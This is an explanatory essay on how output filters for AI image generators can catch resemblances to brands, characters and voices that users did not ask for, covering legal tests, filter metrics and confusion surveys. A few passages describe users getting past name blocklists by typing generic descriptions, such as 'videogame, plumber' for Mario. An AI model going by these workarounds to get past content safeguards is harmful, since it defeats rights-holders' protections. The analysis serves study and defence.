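# Detecting Unrequested Harmful Resemblance in AI-Generated Outputs

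## Harms that depend on how people see an output

A generative AI model produces new pictures, sounds or text from a prompt, usually a sentence or two that a user types. Many companies that offer these models also run an output filter, a program that checks the model's output before the user receives it. Some outputs are hard for such a filter to assess because they have an unrequested resemblance, meaning a likeness to a protected work, a trademark or a real person that the prompt neither named nor required.

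Suppose a user types "a running shoe on a track" and gets a white shoe with slanted stripes down its side. The user mentioned no brand, but the stripes sit about where a well-known sportswear company puts its own. The same picture could be harmful or harmless, depending on how people would see it. An advertiser who used it could mislead shoppers if they would take the shoe for that company's product. If they would see only a striped shoe, a filter has no reason to block the picture.

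Other harms depend only on the content. A service may keep a list of digital fingerprints of files that it must not pass on, such as known images of child abuse. A program computes the fingerprint of each new file and checks it against the list, and the result does not depend on how anyone sees the file. Such a list cannot settle the case of the shoe, which did not exist until the model drew it.

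Removing a logo may not remove a picture's resemblance to a brand. In *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING*, Malarz, Manjak and colleagues (2025) set image generators the goal of drawing a realistic sports shoe, with laces and a sole but no recognizable trademark. Their benchmark covers twelve brands, including Adidas, Nike and Puma, and counts trade dress as well as logos. Trade dress is a product's look when it identifies the maker, such as the shape of a Coca-Cola bottle. In one test, they erased the round badge from 99 generated pictures of BMW cars, and an AI judge still named the brand every time from cues such as the grille and silhouette. This shows that the cues remain in the picture, but because the judge was a model, it doesn't show how many people would notice them.

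### Three judgments

The judgment most relevant to the shoe is confusion about source, the mistaken belief that a company made or backs a product. The trademark test, called likelihood of confusion, is whether an appreciable share of relevant consumers would make that mistake, which surveys can measure. A consumer who is reminded of a brand ("those look like their stripes") is not confused unless they also believe the company made or licensed the shoe.

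An English case depended on this difference. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, overlays a watermark on the copies it displays online. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion sometimes put imitations of that watermark on new pictures. Users did not want them, and one on Reddit found them "quite annoying". In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith (2025) applied the settled rule that bringing an earlier mark to mind is not enough to establish confusion, but still found a likelihood of confusion for three example images. She reasoned that technically skilled users would mostly realize that Getty had not supplied the picture, but that a significant proportion of them would assume that Stability AI, the developer, had trained its model under a Getty licence. She also found that some users of the simpler web service would think the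 picture came from Getty itself.

For copyright, the viewer instead judges whether one work takes enough of the protected expression in a particular drawing, photograph or tune to be substantially similar to it. Some versions of this legal test rely on the impression of a lay person, called the ordinary observer. The comparison does not consider who made the work or who people think made it.

An output can also cause harm because people recognize a character or a person in it, as in "that's Mario" or "that's Paul's voice". He, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* that the keywords "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce Nintendo's Mario consistently.

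These judgments often occur together, but any of them can occur alone. The watermark case involved only confusion, because Smith's finding rested on the mark stamped across the picture and did not require the scene underneath to copy any Getty photograph. Similarity would occur alone if the shoe picture reproduced a little-known photographer's work, including the low sun and the camera angle. Viewers would not recognize anything or think of a company, but the copying would be plain if they saw the two pictures side by side.

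A 2025 case in New York roughly illustrates recognition without the other two. Paul Lehrman, a voice actor, alleged that the company Lovo had sold an AI copy of his voice under the name "Kyle Snow". A customer who picked Kyle Snow was not asking for any real person, but friends and colleagues who heard the voice on a podcast told Lehrman or his fellow plaintiff that it was virtually identical to his. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) took the allegations as true, as a judge must at that early stage. He dismissed most of the trademark and copyright claims but let the claims under New York's law on the misuse of a person's voice go ahead. The law firm Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) explains that the copyright claim over the cloned output failed because copyright covers the original recording, not a new recording that merely imitates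 the voice. A listener who takes the clone for Lehrman is mistaken about who is speaking, but can make that mistake without believing that Lehrman endorses Lovo's product.

Researchers sometimes use recognizability as a proxy for copyright infringement. He et al. found no universal way to quantify infringement, so they asked whether a generated character was "so similar as to be recognized" as an existing one. This seems reasonable for Mario or Batman, but it would miss copying of an obscure photographer's work, which few people would recognize.

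### Where a system can act

An image service can intervene at four points. It can check the prompt and refuse it, using a blocklist of names or a program that classifies requests. It can rewrite the prompt to make it safer. It can steer the generation, for instance with a negative prompt, which lists things for the model to avoid, or with a guardrail inside the generator. It can also check the output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a 2026 product with three checks, one on the request before it reaches the image model, one on all text and images going in, and one on the finished picture before the user sees it.

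A prompt check would not flag "a running shoe on a track", and adding "running shoe" to a blocklist would be absurd. Rewriting a prompt can remove a character's name but still describe the character. When He and colleagues simulated the rewriting step of OpenAI's DALL·E 3 on a request for Mario, the new prompt dropped the name and asked for a middle-aged man with a bushy mustache, a red cap and blue overalls. In a test on requests that named each of 50 characters, rewriting cut the number of characters that their detector found in the outputs from about 30 to about 14. Adding negative prompts containing the character's name and associated keywords reduced it to about 4.

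That last result supports steering only when the negative prompt identifies the character to avoid. With the generic phrase "copyrighted character" as the negative prompt and no rewriting, the count stayed at about 30. A request for a running shoe doesn't indicate which resemblance the system should avoid.

Tests of deployed systems fit this account. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), Hoag, Modas and colleagues ran prompts for 201 characters, celebrities and logos through fourteen image models in March 2026. The three strictest models refused about 80% of the prompts that named their subject, two to five times the rate for prompts that only described it. This pattern suggests that the systems use both name blocklists and image classifiers, though the error messages did not show which stage had refused. *AMCR* (2025), a paper on copyright risk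 in image generation, likewise reports that generic instructions could get protected elements past ChatGPT's filters.

A prompt check could learn to some extent which innocent phrases are risky. In a study of generated characters, He and colleagues found that the words most likely to produce a character were those that often appear beside its name in a large collection of image captions, so a developer could watch for such words. But the check can't predict exactly what a prompt will produce, because generation is partly random. Smith observed that no two of Stable Diffusion's images are exactly alike, and that the watermark might come out as a clear copy or as a mere "splodge". The same request might yield ten plain shoes and then a striped one. A prompt check can at best estimate the average risk across all the pictures a prompt might produce, while an output check can examine the actual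 picture. *DOGS* (2026), a paper on logo generation, similarly concludes that when the prompt is free text, only a filter after generation can catch an infringement, because nothing in the process measures closeness to existing logos.

Developers can also act earlier, by filtering the training data. Smith inferred that Stability had removed enough watermarked images from its later models' training data to keep watermarks from appearing in ordinary use. Filtering suits developers who know in advance which mark to look for.

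A system can check its outputs for harm without checking them for resemblance. OpenAI's published safety evaluation gives results for nine categories, including sexual content, hate and self-harm. None is for brands or fictional characters, although the catch-all category includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. The deployed system may well check for more, but the published figures do not measure it.

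### Scores, thresholds and errors

A filter can check an output for resemblance in two main ways. In the first, a neural network converts the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. The filter then compares the new shoe's embedding *a* with the embedding *b* of a known branded shoe. A common score is the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. In the second, the operator gives the picture to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, and asks whether the picture shows a brand, a character or a known person. If the result is a score, the operator must choose a threshold above which the filter flags the output.

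Any threshold produces errors in two directions. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful output that the filter passes. A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless output that it flags. Take 1,000 invented pictures of shoes, 50 of them harmful by some agreed standard:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Harmless | 60 (false positives) | 890 | 950 |
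| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the filter flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, here 40 of 100, or 40%. A higher threshold would generally mean fewer false alarms and more misses.

Precision also depends on the mix of pictures. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless shoes, the same filter would flag 400 of the harmful ones and about 32 of the harmless ones, so its precision would rise to roughly 93% even though its error rates hadn't changed. Test sets often look more like this even mix than like everyday traffic. When Hoag and colleagues chose their detector, 6,885 of the 14,809 test images were positives. Precision measured on such a set will overstate the precision of a filter that processes mostly harmless pictures in everyday use.

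The table also depends on someone having sorted the pictures into harmful and harmless. *InGuard* (2026), which proposes a guardrail inside the image generator, tests for five controlled characters, including the Japanese cartoon cat Doraemon. Its rules treat "a round blue robot animal without ears" as a harmless lookalike, so flagging one counts as a false positive. Under a policy based on what viewers recognize, the same picture might belong in the top row as harmful, and passing it would be a miss.

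### What the filter has to estimate

When harm depends on how people judge an output, people may disagree, so the filter estimates the share who would make the harmful judgment. For an output *x*, let *s*(*x*) be the share of the relevant group who would make that judgment on encountering *x* in its likely setting. The filter computes an estimate, *ŝ*(*x*), and flags the output when the estimate exceeds a threshold *t*. Under the law or the operator's policy, an output counts as harmful when *s*(*x*) is at least *h*. A miss is an output with *s*(*x*) at or above *h* and *ŝ*(*x*) at or below *t*. An operator who fears misses more than false alarms will set *t* below *h*.

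According to a passage that Smith quotes from an earlier appeal, a court may find trademark infringement if "a significant proportion of the relevant public" is likely to be confused, even when many consumers would not be. If 200 buyers of running shoes look at the striped shoe and 50 of them (25%) believe the sportswear company made it, purely because of the stripes, a majority vote would label the picture harmless, even though trademark law does not require a majority to be confused.

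Judges that return one label per picture, such as the detectors of Hoag and colleagues and of Malarz and colleagues, do not show how many people would see a harmful resemblance. A "no" can be correct for the majority even when a quarter of the public sees one. A model's stated confidence does not provide this proportion either, because being 90% sure of an answer is different from expecting 90% of people to give it.

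Courts do not count how many people would be confused. According to the passage that Smith quotes, assessment through the average consumer does not involve "a statistical test", and a judge can find confusion without a survey. The share of people confused is therefore an engineering approximation of the legal standard, and a filter that estimated it perfectly would still sometimes disagree with a court. Imitating courts directly is difficult because they decide so few cases. The Getty trial took twelve days of hearings and ended in findings of likely confusion about three pictures, while users of Stability's web service had already made 170 million by October 2022, on Getty's figures.

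Choosing whose perception counts can matter as much as estimating what share of those people would see the resemblance. Smith divided Stable Diffusion's users into three classes by how they reached the model. She declined to add a fourth class, ordinary people who are shown a watermarked picture by someone else, because users tend to throw spoiled pictures away. The striped shoe does not look spoiled, so its user may put it in an advertisement, and then the people whose judgment counts are shoppers who never typed a prompt. The choice of group matters even more for a cloned voice, which almost all of the speaker's colleagues may recognize even if almost nobody in a random sample of the public would.

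## Resemblance nobody asked for

The request for a running shoe is an easy case because nothing in it points to a brand. Other requests come closer to describing what the model returns. A likeness is unrequested when the request neither named the protected work, mark or person nor required a likeness to it. Judging whether a request required the likeness is harder than checking it for a name, but a workable rule is that it did if no picture could fit the whole request without the likeness.

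### When a request requires a likeness

By that rule, Mario is unrequested when a model draws him for the prompt "videogame, plumber". A tall plumber, a bald one or a robot with a wrench would also fit both words. An Apple logo in a picture of "a laptop" is unrequested too, because a laptop with a blank lid would fit the prompt.

A long description can leave much less room to draw a different character. Luxi He and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 describe characters in about 60 words without naming them. Suppose such a description mentions a stout man with a bushy mustache, a red cap with an M on it, blue overalls with yellow buttons and white gloves. It is hard to draw all of that without drawing Mario, so the request required the likeness even though it left out the name. If the writer drops the M, then the gloves, then the overalls, the description fits more and more other characters,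 but no single deletion turns a requested Mario into an unrequested one.

A researcher could measure this by giving the description to illustrators who don't know the character and counting how many of their drawings people recognize as him. If nine in ten look like Mario, the description was enough to produce the likeness. If only one in ten does and a model still returns Mario every time, the likeness came mostly from the model. Nearly all illustrators have seen Mario, but the test would work for less famous characters.

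Users sometimes ask for a branded item without naming a brand. In *What's Pulling the Strings?*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested image generators with the prompt "a girl holding a luxury bag with monogram". An invented monogram would satisfy this prompt, so a real fashion house's monogram is still unrequested. The open model Flux-1 put a clearly recognizable logo in 96% of its pictures for this prompt.

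A user can also ask for one work and get another. As He and colleagues point out, the original Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie* is out of copyright, but the modern character is not. If a user asks for the original and the output resembles the modern character, that resemblance is unrequested, even though the user typed "Mickey Mouse".

The definition gives its oddest result when a user avoids the name on purpose. Someone who wants Mario, and knows that the service blocks his name, can type "videogame, plumber" and get him. The likeness still counts as unrequested because the definition depends on the text of the request, and a game designer who needs any plumber at all would type the same text. Hoag and colleagues distinguish the two cases in principle, as "adversarial" and "inadvertent" generation, but their benchmark uses the same nameless prompts for both. A definition based on the user's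 state of mind would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by "unrequested", but no program could apply it.

### Whether intent should matter to a filter

A business that copies a trademark by accident can still infringe it, though an American court may treat bad faith as evidence that consumers are likely to be confused. On copyright, He and colleagues warn that people who type only generic keywords may face liability for the characters that appear in the output. The service's operator may also be liable, whatever its users intended. He and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Chinese court held an image service liable for pictures of the superhero Ultraman.

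The filter's estimate should ignore the user's intent because the people who see a picture don't see the prompt. If a quarter of shoppers would mistake a striped shoe for a famous company's product, they would do so whether the user wanted the stripes or never noticed them. Two identical pictures should therefore get the same score.

The case for considering intent is stronger after detection, when the system decides what to do with a flagged picture. The game designer loses nothing if the service quietly draws a different plumber. A user who typed "Mario" will notice the substitution and may have a license or be planning a parody, so a refusal that gives the reason would serve them better than a substitute.

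Someone who asked for Mario knows what the picture contains and can decide whether it is safe to publish, while someone who didn't ask may publish it without noticing the resemblance. Hoag and colleagues expect this to happen more with less famous subjects, which users are less likely to recognize. That is a reason to be at least as strict with innocent-looking requests as with open ones. If a service were more lenient with them, other users would also learn to write innocent-looking requests.

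### How generic words produce a character

The experiments that made this problem well known date from 2024 and used models that are now old. He et al. chose 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Disney, Nintendo and Sega, and ran most of their tests on Playground v2.5, an open image generator. They used OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-4V to judge whether each picture showed the character, and its judgments matched the majority view of six human annotators on about 82% of a sample. The generator produced about 60% of the characters when prompted with their names and about 48% when prompted with 60-word descriptions that left the names out. Removing the names therefore reduced the number of characters produced by only about a fifth.

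Both figures are shares of characters, so they don't measure the chance that an innocent request returns one. The researchers started with a character and looked for words that would produce it, which ordinary users do not do. Many of the descriptions were probably also so detailed that any output matching them would have to resemble the character.

Their keyword tests come closer to an unrequested likeness. The researchers had GPT-4 generate 50 words for each character, then ranked the words in several ways to see which were most likely to produce the character. One ranking used the cosine similarity between the word's embedding and the name's. Another used co-occurrence, scoring each word *w* by the number of texts in a collection *D* that contain both *w* and the character's name *C*.

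Counts from LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned web images, gave the most effective words in most comparisons. Five of these words produced almost as many characters as a full description did, and twenty produced more. Counts from text-only collections generally worked less well, and He and colleagues think this is because image generators more commonly train on LAION.

That explanation fits how these models learn. An image generator trains on pairs of pictures and captions. If the captions that contain both "videogame" and "plumber" mostly accompany pictures of Mario, Mario is the most typical picture for those words in the training data. Misspelled names mostly failed to produce the characters, perhaps for a related reason. When He and colleagues changed one letter of each name, the generator produced only 8 of the 50 characters, and when they changed three letters, it produced one.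 A blocklist that catches misspellings would have stopped requests that mostly failed anyway, but it would have let the generic words through.

The keyword counts show only a correlation, since the words that appear most often beside a name may simply be the ones that describe the character best. In a more direct test of the cause, Chang and colleagues collected 125 pictures of Pepsi and changed "pepsi cola" to "cola" in the captions. They duplicated these to make 500 examples, mixed them with 100,000 ordinary captioned pictures, so that the altered examples made up about 0.5% of the data, and trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on the mixture. After the first two passes through the data, the model still drew cola without a brand. A clear Pepsi logo appeared in 3.4% of its cola pictures after four passes, 29.0% after six and 54.8% after ten. Captions that pair a generic word with one brand's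 pictures are therefore enough to cause an unrequested logo, and such captions occur on the web without anyone planting them.

### Rewriting, steering and the limits of reading the prompt

For requests that named the character, the full results of He and colleagues on Playground v2.5 show how much rewriting and negative prompts each contributed. The table gives the number of characters detected, averaged over three runs:

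| Negative prompt | Request left as it was | Request rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" and ten associated keywords | 23.3 | 7.0 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The character's name and the same ten keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Negative prompts did little while the name stayed in the request. Once rewriting had removed the name, putting ten associated keywords in the negative prompt helped about as much as putting the name there. Rewriting tended to fail when it left such keywords in the request. Of the five words that appeared most often with the name in LAION, failed rewrites contained 0.67 on average and successful ones 0.39. The pictures still showed the general thing the user wanted, such as a cartoon mouse. An automatic score for this, from 0 to 1, rose from 0.75 with no intervention to 0.81 with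 the full combination of rewriting and negative prompts.

Results were weaker for requests that didn't name the character. He et al. tested these requests without rewriting them, using only the character's name as the negative prompt, which specifies what the generator should avoid. Detected characters fell from 21 to about 10 for descriptions and from about 20 to about 12 for five LAION keywords, so roughly half or more of the likenesses remained.

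A deployed system would have to identify from the prompt which character to avoid. To test whether this was feasible, He and colleagues asked a language model whether a text resembled any copyrighted character. It caught 94% of 200 character descriptions and wrongly flagged only 3% of 200 ordinary prompts. But the descriptions were detailed enough that they may well require the character, and the researchers picked the ordinary prompts because they were unlikely to cause trouble, so the test didn't cover prompts like "videogame, plumber".

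The small false alarm rate would also matter in everyday use. If one request in 1,000 described a protected character, then in 100,000 requests the detector would correctly flag about 94 and wrongly flag about 3,300. This is tolerable if a flag only adds a negative prompt, but a service that refused every flagged request would mostly refuse people who hadn't asked for a protected character.

Some safeguards don't cover requests that leave out a character's name. In the character portion of the training data for *InGuard*, a prompt counts as a violation when it directly mentions one of the five controlled characters. The benign prompts include requests for lookalikes and for other copyrighted characters, such as Luffy from the manga *One Piece*. A guardrail can match all of those labels and still let a prompt that doesn't name a character produce one. DALL·E 3 had a similar gap in 2024: it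 blocked requests that named a character, but He and colleagues used 60-word descriptions to generate some of the same characters.

The risk is hard to judge from the words alone because it also depends on which pictures a particular model has learned to associate with them. The same harmless sentence can therefore be safe on one service and risky on another.

### Logos in pictures of ordinary things

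Chang and colleagues measured how large that difference can be. They wrote 30 prompts about everyday objects, such as "a girl holding a laptop" and "a girl drinking a can of cola", and ran them through nine image models. They repeated every prompt with "with brand" added and again with "without brand" added, then checked all 79,200 pictures by hand. These prompts were built around objects rather than brands, so they are much closer to innocent requests than the character descriptions are. The table gives the percentage of pictures with a clearly recognizable logo for eight of the models. The ninth, DALL·E 2, produced none.

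| Model | Laptop | Laptop, "without brand" | Cola | Cola, "without brand" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 6 | 2 | 41 | 21 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 12 | 59 | 74 | 0 |
| Flux-1 | 24 | 59 | 59 | 49 |
| DALL·E 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 35 |
| Midjourney | 85 | 55 | 35 | 30 |
| TongYiWangXiang | 20 | 35 | 70 | 85 |

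The rates for the last three models are based on only 20 pictures each, so Midjourney's 85% is 17 pictures, and a change from 20% to 35% is a difference of three. The five open models produced 160 pictures for each wording. Even allowing for the small samples, the same five words carried almost no risk on some models and a very high risk on another. A check based only on the prompt would need to be calibrated separately for each model and recalibrated after each update.

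Asking for no brand did not reliably remove logos. It removed them from Stable Diffusion 3.5's cola pictures but made them about five times as common in its laptop pictures. This may be because "brand" often appears in captions of pictures with logos, and image generators handle "without" badly.

DALL·E 3 drew no logos in its 60 laptop pictures but drew them in 8 of its 20 potato chip pictures. Chang and colleagues speculate that a brand detector was checking the finished pictures, and if so, it covered computer brands better than snack brands.

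For nearly every object that models added logos to, a single brand accounted for more than 73% of the branded pictures. Newer open models tended to produce more logos as their pictures became more realistic, and Malarz and colleagues found the same trend with prompts meant to elicit a brand. Better image quality alone won't remove the problem, because a more realistic laptop is more likely to resemble a real product.

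ConceptLens, the research tool Chang and colleagues presented, did not count these logos and could not have removed the training pictures that led to them. It looks for mismatches between a picture and its caption, and a picture of a cola bottle with a Coca-Cola logo fits the caption "a bottle of cola".

### Measuring and reducing brand bias

In *CIDER*, Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025) use "brand bias" to mean the tendency to return famous brands for generic prompts. For example, a generator asked for "a red supercar parked in front of a fast food restaurant" may produce a Ferrari and a McDonald's. They count a brand's characteristic style as well as its marks, so a fairy-tale castle in Disney's style would qualify even without a logo.

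Their method, also called CIDER, begins with the finished picture. One detector looks for logos, and another compares the picture's embedding with those of known brand styles. If either finds a match, a vision-language model breaks the branded element into its visual features and proposes alternatives. Each alternative *a* gets the score

*S*(*a*) = *w*(1 − cos(*a*, *f*)) + (1 − *w*) cos(*a*, *p*),

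where *f* is the branded feature, *p* is the subject of the prompt, and the cosines compare the embeddings of their descriptions. A high score means that the alternative is far from the brand but still suits the subject. The system adds the best alternatives to the prompt and generates the picture again. The researchers set *w* to 0.4, because lower values tended to replace one brand with another and higher values produced incoherent ideas.

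To measure the result, they introduced the Brand Neutrality Score. A vision-language model lists the brands in a picture with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each, from the highest, *s*₁, downwards. The score is

BNS = exp(−0.75 × (*s*₁ + 0.9*s*₂ + 0.81*s*₃ + …)).

A picture with no detected brand scores 100%. One brand detected at full confidence lowers the score to about 47%, and two lower it to about 24%.

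On 220 prompts written to provoke brand bias, four image generators had average scores between 30% and 32%, where a higher score means less bias. Negative prompts such as "no logo" raised the averages to between 34% and 39%, and CIDER raised them to between 44% and 52%. Under Shen and colleagues' scoring formula, the averages with CIDER are close to the score of a picture in which the detection model is certain of one brand. An average can hide a mixture of clean and heavily branded pictures, but a large share of the pictures must still have contained something that the detection model took for a brand. The results therefore don't seem to support Shen and colleagues' claim that CIDER "effectively eliminates" the bias.

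The score has other weaknesses as a measure of what people would see. Shen and colleagues wanted a prominent brand to count more than several minor ones, but the score relies on the model's confidence, which can be as high for a small, sharp logo in a corner as for a large one. The same vision-language model also proposed the alternatives and graded the outcome, so both steps would have missed any brand it didn't recognize. When the researchers asked graduate students to choose the better pictures, the students favored CIDER's, but their choices ranked the methods and didn't estimate how many viewers would think of a brand.

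CIDER is still a useful design for unrequested resemblance because it checks the generated image and changes the prompt only after detecting a problem, rather than predicting the problem from the prompt.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Newer models and stronger safeguards have not ended the problem. Hoag and colleagues found in March 2026 that all fourteen models they tested readily produced recognizable characters, celebrities or logos. The models refused requests for logos least often, and logos appeared most often. A language model wrote the prompts that didn't name their targets by describing each target's appearance, so those results, like the 2024 figures, do not show how often ordinary requests produce a resemblance. The researchers work for Sony, which has its own characters to protect.

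Film studios have been pressing developers to do more to protect copyright. In February 2026 the Motion Picture Association, which represents the large Hollywood studios, sent a cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the video generator Seedance and the image generator Seedream. In August they signed an agreement to strengthen copyright protections in both products, according to ETtoday's *生成電影角色引發版權疑慮 字節跳動與好萊塢現達成AI著作權協議* (2026), which cites Reuters.

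The widest recent test comes from VN.ai, a startup that checks generative AI for copyright violations and so gains business when the problem looks serious. Its first quarterly report, published in October 2026, covered 15 popular models. According to Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a Russian news story about the report, every model produced a protected character at least once without the user naming the character. These models included Google's Nano Banana and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, although Seedance had improved noticeably after the studios' demands. Midjourney v8.1 reproduced studio characters most often.

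Counting whether a model returned an unrequested character "at least once" doesn't separate rare failures from frequent ones. In a test of 1,000 prompts, a model that did so for one prompt in 100 would almost certainly be counted, and so would a model that did so for every second prompt. The report's more striking percentages don't measure how often someone who asks for a plumber gets Mario, either. Midjourney's 37% is the share of prompts for which it put well-known characters into unsuitable scenes, such as violence or drug use. The 55% for the Chinese model MiniMax H3 is also a brand-safety figure, for videos made from an image that the user supplied.

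## Likelihood of confusion and the surveys that measure it

Trademark cases already depend on the kind of judgment a filter has to predict. The test, likelihood of confusion, is whether shoppers would likely be mistaken about who made or backs a product. For about a century, American courts have considered survey evidence of what shoppers believe.

### What courts weigh

American judges decide whether confusion is likely by weighing several factors. The lists of factors differ between appeals courts, but Bartholomew, Zhang and colleagues, in The Trademark Reporter (2023), find the same six in all of them: how similar the marks are, how strong the older mark is, what the defendant intended, how sophisticated the buyers are, whether anyone has actually been confused, and how closely the goods are related. For the striped shoe, several of these would favor the sportswear company, because its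 stripes are famous and both products are running shoes. But runners who study a shoe before buying it are less likely to be confused, and an advertiser who never noticed the stripes did not intend to copy them.

Only evidence of actual confusion shows directly what consumers think, and a company can win an infringement case without it. The other factors are indirect signs, and in 1948 Judge Jerome Frank called a conclusion drawn from such signs a "shaky kind of guess". To check his own guess about whether Miss Seventeen girdles would seem connected with *Seventeen* magazine, he questioned some teenage girls and their mothers and sisters. Studies of court decisions have since found that the visual similarity of the marks usually carries the most weight.

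English courts make a "global assessment", which considers many of the same factors but doesn't list the defendant's intent. According to the summary of the law in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the watermark case, consumers can rarely compare two marks directly and must rely on an imperfect memory of the older one. Confusion is also more likely when the older mark is highly distinctive. A filter that compares embeddings does compare the marks directly, and if it applies one threshold to every brand, it also ignores how distinctive each one is.

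### The Eveready survey

In a 1976 case, Union Carbide, the maker of Eveready batteries and flashlights, sued a company called Ever-Ready that sold lamps. In the survey format that takes its name from the case, respondents see only the newer product. As Bartholomew and colleagues describe it, the interviewer then asks three questions, roughly as follows:

1. Which company is behind this product, in your opinion?
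2. Why do you say that?
3. What else does that company sell?

An answer that names the older company counts as confusion. The last question identifies people who have that company in mind but don't know its name. This mattered in the original case, where hardly anyone named Union Carbide but many named the batteries and flashlights it sold.

Asking respondents why they gave their answer helps separate confusion from guessing. If a respondent looks at the striped shoe and names the sportswear company "because of the stripes", the stripes caused the mistake. If the reason is "they make most running shoes", the respondent might have given the same answer for any shoe.

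Respondents in an Eveready survey have to think of the company unaided, so the format suits famous brands. It works badly for a small shoemaker that few runners could name, even if the copy would fool the shoemaker's own customers. Bartholomew and colleagues quote a survey specialist, E. Deborah Jay, who concludes that Eveready surveys are better at proving that confusion is likely than that it is unlikely.

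The format can also exaggerate confusion. Many shoppers would never wonder who made a shoe, but a survey respondent has to come up with an answer, and the question may suggest a connection they would not have made in a shop. Small differences in the wording of the Eveready questions can move a result across the legal threshold. For example, asking whether a restaurant "is connected with or related to any other restaurants" practically leads respondents to think of one.

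### The Squirt survey

The other standard format comes from a 1980 case between the owner of Squirt, a soft drink, and Seven-Up, which was selling a drink called Quirst. The interviewer presents both marks and asks whether they are "put out by the same company or by different companies". Surveyors usually then ask why. They may also ask people who answered "different companies" whether the two have a business connection, or whether one needed the other's permission.

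Because the survey shows respondents the older mark, it can detect confusion about a brand they had never heard of. This makes it the usual choice for less famous marks, provided that people would come across both products in the market, for instance on the same shelf or page of search results.

If shoppers would not normally see the two products together, the survey creates the comparison it is meant to measure. A person who sees two striped shoes side by side and is asked whether one company makes both will look for a link. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit warned in 2013 that pairing the marks can suggest "the very answer most helpful" to the company that is suing. Surveyors can reduce the problem by showing the older product first, then the disputed one among several others, so that respondents don't know which pair matters.

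A user who has just generated a picture normally sees it without the original beside it, which is closer to the conditions of an Eveready survey. But an Eveready survey would be a poor test for an obscure designer's shoe. An operator who labeled training data only with these surveys would train the filter to protect only famous brands.

### Control groups and net confusion

Some people will name the famous company no matter which shoe they see. To measure how many, the surveyor randomly assigns respondents to two groups. The test group sees the disputed shoe, and the control group answers the same questions about a shoe that is as similar as possible but lacks the disputed feature, here the slanted stripes. Net confusion is the share confused in the test group minus the share confused in the control group.

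Suppose 200 people see the striped shoe and 64 of them (32%) say that the sportswear company made it. Another 200 see the same shoe with plain sides, and 24 of them (12%) also say that the company made it. Net confusion is then 32% − 12% = 20%. Using the gross figure of 32% would attribute to the stripes mistakes that people also make without them.

The 20% is an estimate, and other samples of 400 people would give slightly different answers. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares confused in the two groups and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in them, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

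(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂].

For the shoe, the interval is 20 ± 7.9 percentage points, or about 12% to 28%. With 50 people in each group, it would run from about 4% to 36%, which is too wide to be very informative. Narrowing it to between 15% and 25% would take about 500 people in each group.

The formula covers only sampling error, and a badly chosen control can easily matter more. If the control shoe has two straight stripes, which may be part of what the company objects to, 22% of people might name the company, and net confusion would fall to 10%. If the control is a brown hiking boot, which differs from the test shoe in many ways unrelated to stripes, perhaps 2% would name the company, and net confusion would rise to 30%.

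Good controls are easier to make for generated pictures, since an image editor can remove the stripes and leave the rest alone. But the surveyor still has to know which features cause the resemblance. When Malarz and colleagues erased the badge from generated pictures of BMWs, an AI judge still recognized the brand from the grille and the silhouette. If people did the same, a survey that used the badgeless car as its control would subtract the confusion those features caused. It would measure the badge's effect fairly but understate the effect of the whole picture.

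A filter trained on gross survey results would have the opposite fault. It would learn that any running shoe looks somewhat like the market leader's, because some respondents name the market leader whichever shoe they are shown. When the law or the operator's policy is about confusion that the design causes, the filter should estimate the net share.

### How much confusion is enough

No court has fixed a percentage that proves likely confusion. As a rough guide, American lawyers often treat a net result above 25% as solid support for a claim and one below 10% as evidence against it, while the effect of results in between depends on the other evidence. The cases fit this guide loosely. In 1976 a federal appeals court found 15% enough to support a claim by the makers of Beefeater gin against a restaurant called Sign of the Beefeater. In 1983 the same court treated 7.6% as evidence against confusion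 between Yogowhip and Miracle Whip salad dressings. In 1987 another appeals court upheld an order against "Mutant of Omaha" T-shirts, relying on a survey in which only about 10% of respondents connected them with the insurer Mutual of Omaha.

Not all of those older percentages subtract a control group's result, because control groups became routine only later. Strictly speaking, they can't be compared with the shoe's 20%.

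The dispute over the "Bad Spaniels" dog toy, a squeaky imitation of a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle, shows that a survey percentage does not settle whether confusion is likely. In Jack Daniel's survey, 29% of the people who saw photographs of the toy said that Jack Daniel's had made, sponsored or approved it. A district court found infringement in 2018. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2023 with instructions to take the parody into account. In 2025, with the survey result unchanged, the district court decided that confusion was unlikely, although it still held that the toy harmed the whiskey's reputation.

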